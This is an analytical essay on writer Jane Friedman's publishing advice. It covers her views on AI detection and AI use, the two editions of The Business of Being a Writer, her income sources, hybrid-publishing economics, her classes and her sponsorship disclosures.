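In 2026, publishers cancelled several books after allegations that the authors had used AI. Friedman told Marketplace, in *The publishing industry's AI battle* (2026), that publishers were privately trying to work out how much AI assistance would make a book cost them more than it could earn. Ten days later, in *Why the AI Detection Scandals Will End*, Friedman (2026) predicted that the public scandals would soon fade. She argues that those books were written and bought before publishers were looking for AI. She expects agents and publishers to now run manuscripts through detectors such as Pangram before anyone outside can, and to deal with problems in private.

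This seems right about the direction, but "probably quite soon" may be optimistic, since books often take a year or more to reach the shops and some that nobody checked have yet to come out. Private checks could also be worse for honest writers. Friedman concedes that Pangram is sometimes wrong, and an author it wrongly flags may just get a rejection, with no chance to dispute the result.

By November, Friedman was describing her own uses of AI. In *How I've Used AI to Improve My Writing Business* (2026), she reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, built a new search page for her site in under an hour. It also cut the time it takes to turn each newsletter issue into separate web articles from two or three hours to less than 15 minutes. One of Claude's reports shows which of her talks bring in paying subscribers. She thinks that banning AI or shaming people who use it is unproductive, and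 that writers who understand it will have more influence over how it is used. She expects some people to call this view "pro-AI".

Many writers' main objection is that AI companies trained their models on copyrighted books without permission or payment, which Friedman acknowledges as the "original sin of training". Her argument is about what writers should do next, and the hours they might save on a website don't answer that objection. It also applies to JaneBot, the chatbot she built with a company called Soqratic, which answers only from her own writing but still runs on a large language model. Any remedy for what the companies have already done will have to come from lawsuits and licensing deals, which she follows closely in the newsletter.

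## The Business of Being a Writer, and her courses, speaking and consulting

Friedman's book *The Business of Being a Writer* is for people at an earlier stage than the newsletter's readers, who already work in publishing or write for a living. It is aimed especially at creative writing students. In *Jane Friedman on the Business of Writing*, a 2025 interview, she says an editor at the University of Chicago Press approached her, wanting a guide for writers and for the professors, editors and small presses around AWP, the association of American writing programs. Friedman understood the need because, she says, on any AWP panel about careers or money, someone would wish they had known that writing wouldn't pay off their student loans.

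She had self-published her previous book, *Publishing 101*, in late 2015 for people who already knew her. A university press could reach students who didn't, and might get their professors to talk about business in class. Friedman disclosed in 2021 that *The Business of Being a Writer* had earned her a $5,000 advance and another $20,000 in royalties, about the same as *Publishing 101*, which had been on sale for two years longer. It is less clear whether professors took up the subject. Her biography at Lighthouse Writers says that many writing and publishing programs use the book as a classroom text, but it doesn't say how many.

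### The argument

In the 2018 CMOS Shop Talk interview *Jane Friedman talks about the business of being a writer*, Friedman said that people who write just for fun can ignore the business, but that trying to get published is "a business proposition". Writers who want to be published have to ask who their ideal reader is, which publishers serve that reader, and whether they need to revise the work before an editor will accept it.

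Writers also have to ask what they will live on. Friedman writes in *My New Book Is Available* that very few people can live on books alone, and that the average advance doesn't cover even a year. In *4 key ways that writers earn money*, a lesson from the free e-mail course she ran before the second edition, she divides writers' income into sales of their work, patronage (including grants and readers' pledges), advertising, and services such as teaching and editing. Many writers combine two or three of these. She likes to point out that Fitzgerald wrote for magazines, Faulkner wrote scripts and Chekhov wrote for newspapers.

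Friedman also considers a day job as valid a business model as any other. Her theory is hard to fault because almost any source of income qualifies, but this also means that a poet with a salary can follow her advice without writing poems to suit the market.

Friedman doesn't tell writers to avoid publishers, which take the financial risk and make an unknown author look bigger. But she also wants authors to have their own readers, so they don't depend on one company's permission. In *Which publishing path is most profitable?*, she concludes that authors who can switch between traditional publishing and self-publishing are earning the best profits. That may well be true, but it gives writers little guidance. An author can switch freely only when both readers and publishers want the work, so the ability to switch may be more a result of success than a cause of it.

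### Her own income as an example

In *Where My Money Comes From*, Friedman (2025) reports that editing query letters and synopses brought in 24% of her revenue in 2016, and consulting another 17%. Both meant selling her time to individual clients, and she had given up all one-on-one work by 2024.

Her profits in 2024 included $147,000 from her own online classes and talks and $130,000 from classes she hosted for other instructors. The paid newsletter supplied a quarter of her profits, advertising 6% and in-person speaking 5%. Royalties and traditional freelance writing came to 2%. These figures imply a total of about $450,000, of which *The Business of Being a Writer* contributed $5,520, or just over 1%.

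So Friedman's own accounts support what she says about books. They are a less useful model for a novelist, because 62% of the profit came from online teaching, mostly of other writers, who will pay to learn how to get published, while readers of a novel seldom want a class. The novelist Hallie Ephron, recommending the book on the Jungle Red blog in 2018, said she combined fiction, nonfiction, magazine pieces, speaking and teaching. She was also grateful for savings from a thirty-year career and for a husband with a wage.

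### The 2018 and 2025 editions

Friedman wrote most of the first edition in 2016, so its advice on social media was already about two years old when it came out. For the second edition she changed nearly every section. The contents pages of *The Business of Being a Writer, Second Edition* (2025) show how she divided the space:

| Part | Pages | Share of the six parts |
|---|---|---|
| Mindset | 22 | 6% |
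| Platform | 50 | 15% |
| Book publishing | 138 | 40% |
| Publishing short work | 32 | 9% |
| Making a living | 68 | 20% |
| Business basics | 32 | 9% |

*The Business of Being a Writer* gives twice as many pages to books as to making a living, although Friedman says books rarely provide one. She explains in *The Second Edition of The Business of Being a Writer Officially Releases* that the questions she hears most have always been how to publish and how to sell a book. White (2019), reviewing the first edition in *"The Business of Being a Writer" by Jane Friedman*, thought its most important message was that a book is a milestone on the way to a wider career.

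In the 2018 edition, author platform came in the fourth of five parts, after the chapters on getting published. It now comes second. Friedman still doesn't think platform comes before the writing, but she wanted to deal with it early because agents and publishers talk about it constantly and contradict each other. She also expanded the advice on marketing, self-publishing and hybrid publishing because more writers were choosing to pay for or manage publication themselves. The publisher presents the section on business and legal matters as new, but it is only partly new, because the first edition had appendices on contracts and legal issues. Those topics are now in the main text, along with taxes and setting up a company. Friedman limited artificial intelligence to a sidebar because she expected anything longer to date quickly.

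Magazines lost the most space. The first edition had a chapter on the magazine industry and another on online media, and Friedman then saw online media and journalism as significant even in novelists' careers. By 2025 she was describing the magazine industry as "fast disappearing". Its decline doesn't undermine her general advice to have several sources of income, and perhaps strengthens it. But writing for magazines, one of the alternatives to living on books, had become an unreliable way to earn money within seven years, and the newsletters and subscriptions she now recommends could become unreliable too.

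### Reviews, and the case against market thinking

Reviewers liked the book. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Business of Being a Writer* (2018), recommended it for every writer's desk and singled out the section on how publishers weigh a book's costs against its likely sales. The review was not wholly independent, since Friedman wrote a column for the magazine's BookLife site, as it acknowledged. Library Journal gave the book a starred review. The British reviewer Terry Freedman had misgivings before reading it, because American legal advice won't always apply in Britain. In *The Business of Being a Writer Review + Friedman Interview*, Friedman told Bourgeois that writing a book is "the last thing I want to do". In the same piece, Bourgeois recommended using the second edition as an encyclopedia, except for the opening part on mindset, which she said no one should skip.

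Lee (2025), in *Resource Spotlight the Business of Being a Writer*, remembered creative writing classes that scorned Stephen King and treated only prize-winning literary fiction for adults as worth reading. She then signed her first publishing deal without knowing what she was getting into. Lee is exactly the kind of student Friedman wanted to reach, though one writer's memory can't show how common such classes are.

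The serious version of the attitude Lee met is that writers who think about the market will write worse books. Ploughshares' *Stop Fearing the Business of Writing* calls it misguided to equate success with corruption, but says the idea has long haunted writers. Manjula Martin, Friedman's former partner at Scratch, instead doubted that most literary work could fit a profit model at all. Friedman finds the tension between art and business productive, and gives her reasons most fully in *Balancing the art and the business* (2025). She asks whether a piece of work satisfies the writer's creative goals, earns money, or brings visibility and new readers. Most work won't do all three, so writers should know what they are giving up.

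She offers three examples. Louisa May Alcott thought her publisher's idea for a girls' story was stupid, but she wrote *Little Women* for the money. Jorge Luis Borges wrote some of his most famous stories after his wealthy family fell on hard times and he took a job in a municipal library. George Eliot left her publisher to take a record advance for *Romola*, though people remember her for other novels.

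Only Alcott's case shows the market prompting a great book. Borges had a salary, so his case supports having a day job, and Eliot's story could equally support the opposing view. All three are famous, and nobody can list the books that writers spoiled or abandoned because of what sells. The examples refute the claim that commerce always damages art, but they can't show how often it does.

Friedman concedes part of the objection. She thinks early-career writers risk losing their convictions by listening too closely to agents and publishers. She knows she has crossed a line when she doesn't respect her readers or herself. This test is sensible, but a writer who badly needs the money has a reason not to apply it.

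### The website, the chart and hybrid publishing

Friedman publishes new free articles on her website every week, some by guests, and the site gets more than 100,000 visits a month by her count. Since 2013 it has offered a free chart of the main ways to publish a book, which anyone can copy for a class. In the 2023–2024 version, Friedman sorts them largely by who takes the financial risk. She includes traditional publishing, self-publishing, companies that charge authors, small presses (which pay little or nothing upfront and avoid print runs), and work that writers post directly for readers, such as fan fiction and newsletters. She also warns authors against the imprints of Author Solutions, a company F+W had gone into business with more than a decade earlier.

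In *How Publishing Has Changed Since 2015*, Friedman (2025) explains that she had wanted to keep the chart to one sheet, but the non-traditional paths had multiplied and needed their own. Brooke Warner, who runs the hybrid publisher She Writes Press, found the new version useful but biased. In a reply reprinted in The Collective Book Studio's *Hybrid Huzzah*, Warner objected to Friedman's warning against seeing hybrid publishing as a "level up" from self-publishing. She wrote that a book from a legitimate hybrid with traditional distribution "will absolutely do better". She said the sales prove it, but gave no figures comparing the two.

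In an exercise from Friedman's lesson on profits, an imaginary hybrid publisher charges an author $8,500, plus $6,000 to print 2,000 copies, and pays the author $5.00 for each print sale and $3.50 for each ebook. If half the sales are ebooks, the author averages $4.25 a copy and has to sell about 3,400 copies to recover the $14,500. A self-publishing author who spent the same amount would earn about $6.00 a copy at Amazon's rates on the same mix, and would break even at about 2,400 copies. On these terms, the hybrid has to sell about 40% more copies to leave the author equally well off. The gap widens if most sales are ebooks, or if the self-publishing author skips the print run.

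In *Change of the decade*, an interview for the newsletter of the publisher Sutherland House, Friedman said that entrepreneurs who use a book to further their business tend to be very happy with hybrid publishers. She worries about novelists and memoirists who can't get a traditional deal and can't face self-publishing. She had seen people spend more than $100,000, sell a lot of copies and make a profit of about $5,000. Friedman hears mostly complaints, and Warner has a company to defend, so neither is an ideal source. In *Publishing in 2025*, the novelist Fox (2025) sensibly sent her readers to both.

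### Electric Speed and the classes

Since 2009, Friedman has sent out Electric Speed, a free newsletter of tools and resources for creative people. It now goes out every other Saturday to more than 30,000 subscribers, according to *I send a lot of email newsletters*.

Friedman also fills her online classes through her mailing lists. In *The Mission of My Online Classes*, she says most cost $25 and typically enrol 200 to 400 students. After payment fees, she and the instructor each get $11 to $12 per student, so an instructor earns roughly $2,200 to $4,800 from a class. She reviews the curriculum and promises students that nobody will try to sell them something more expensive. Mark Griffin, her husband and business partner, handles registration, technical checks and recordings. He joined in June 2019, and she began hosting her own webinars that autumn, just before the pandemic. Online teaching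 rose from 26% of her revenue in 2016 to 48% in 2020.

By summer 2026 the usual price was $35, or $25 for early booking, still well below the $89 to $99 that Writer's Digest charged for classes Friedman taught there. In one of those classes, that June, she used recent book deals to show what sells a memoir and why authors without a sizable platform should look to small and university presses.

She has also taught through larger organisations. She wrote a 100,000-word script in three months for The Great Courses, which sells recorded lectures, and then delivered it on camera. Bluprint's *How to Publish Your Book* describes a class that covers the process from finalising the manuscript to pitching, contracts and marketing. She also worked with the Authors Guild to write its guide to self-publishing.

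### Speaking, consulting and disclosure

Friedman has spoken at hundreds of events since 2001. In 2016 she gave an online talk for independent authors on balancing time, money and creativity. Self-Publishing Advice's *The Business of Being An Author* advertised the talk as including a preview of her forthcoming book. Catapult's *Publishing* describes a one-day workshop she taught for Catapult on when writers should work for exposure and when they should insist on cash. Goucher College's *The Business of Being a Writer* records a 2025 talk she gave at the college about what had changed for writers. The director of Goucher's nonfiction MFA had endorsed the second edition of Friedman's book, so it was reaching at least some of the professors it was meant for.

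In-person speaking earned her $23,000 in 2024, and she still accepts invitations that pay little or nothing. She says she has little time to promote the book separately, and an appearance also promotes everything else she sells. Someone who hears her speak may join the free newsletter, take a $25 class and later subscribe to The Bottom Line. This works because she has so much to sell. A novelist with one book, earning perhaps $5 a copy, would need to sell 100 copies at an unpaid event to make $500.

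Friedman's consulting included one-on-one advice and work on authors' book proposals. In her older biography, she names 21 organisations she has "consulted with or participated in initiatives with", among them Southern New Hampshire University, United Bible Societies and Publishers Weekly. Readers can use the list to check whether she discloses past clients as promised, but it doesn't separate clients from other partners or give dates, fees or the work she did.

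According to the same biography, no company pays her to recommend its services. But a 2026 issue of Electric Speed, *Midlife productivity*, includes a clearly labelled sponsorship from Tertulia, which builds author websites and advertises its product as "recommended by Jane Friedman herself". Friedman states separately that nobody pays her to mention the resources on her own list. She may have recommended Tertulia long before it bought the space, but a reader could easily mistake the advertisement for her advice.
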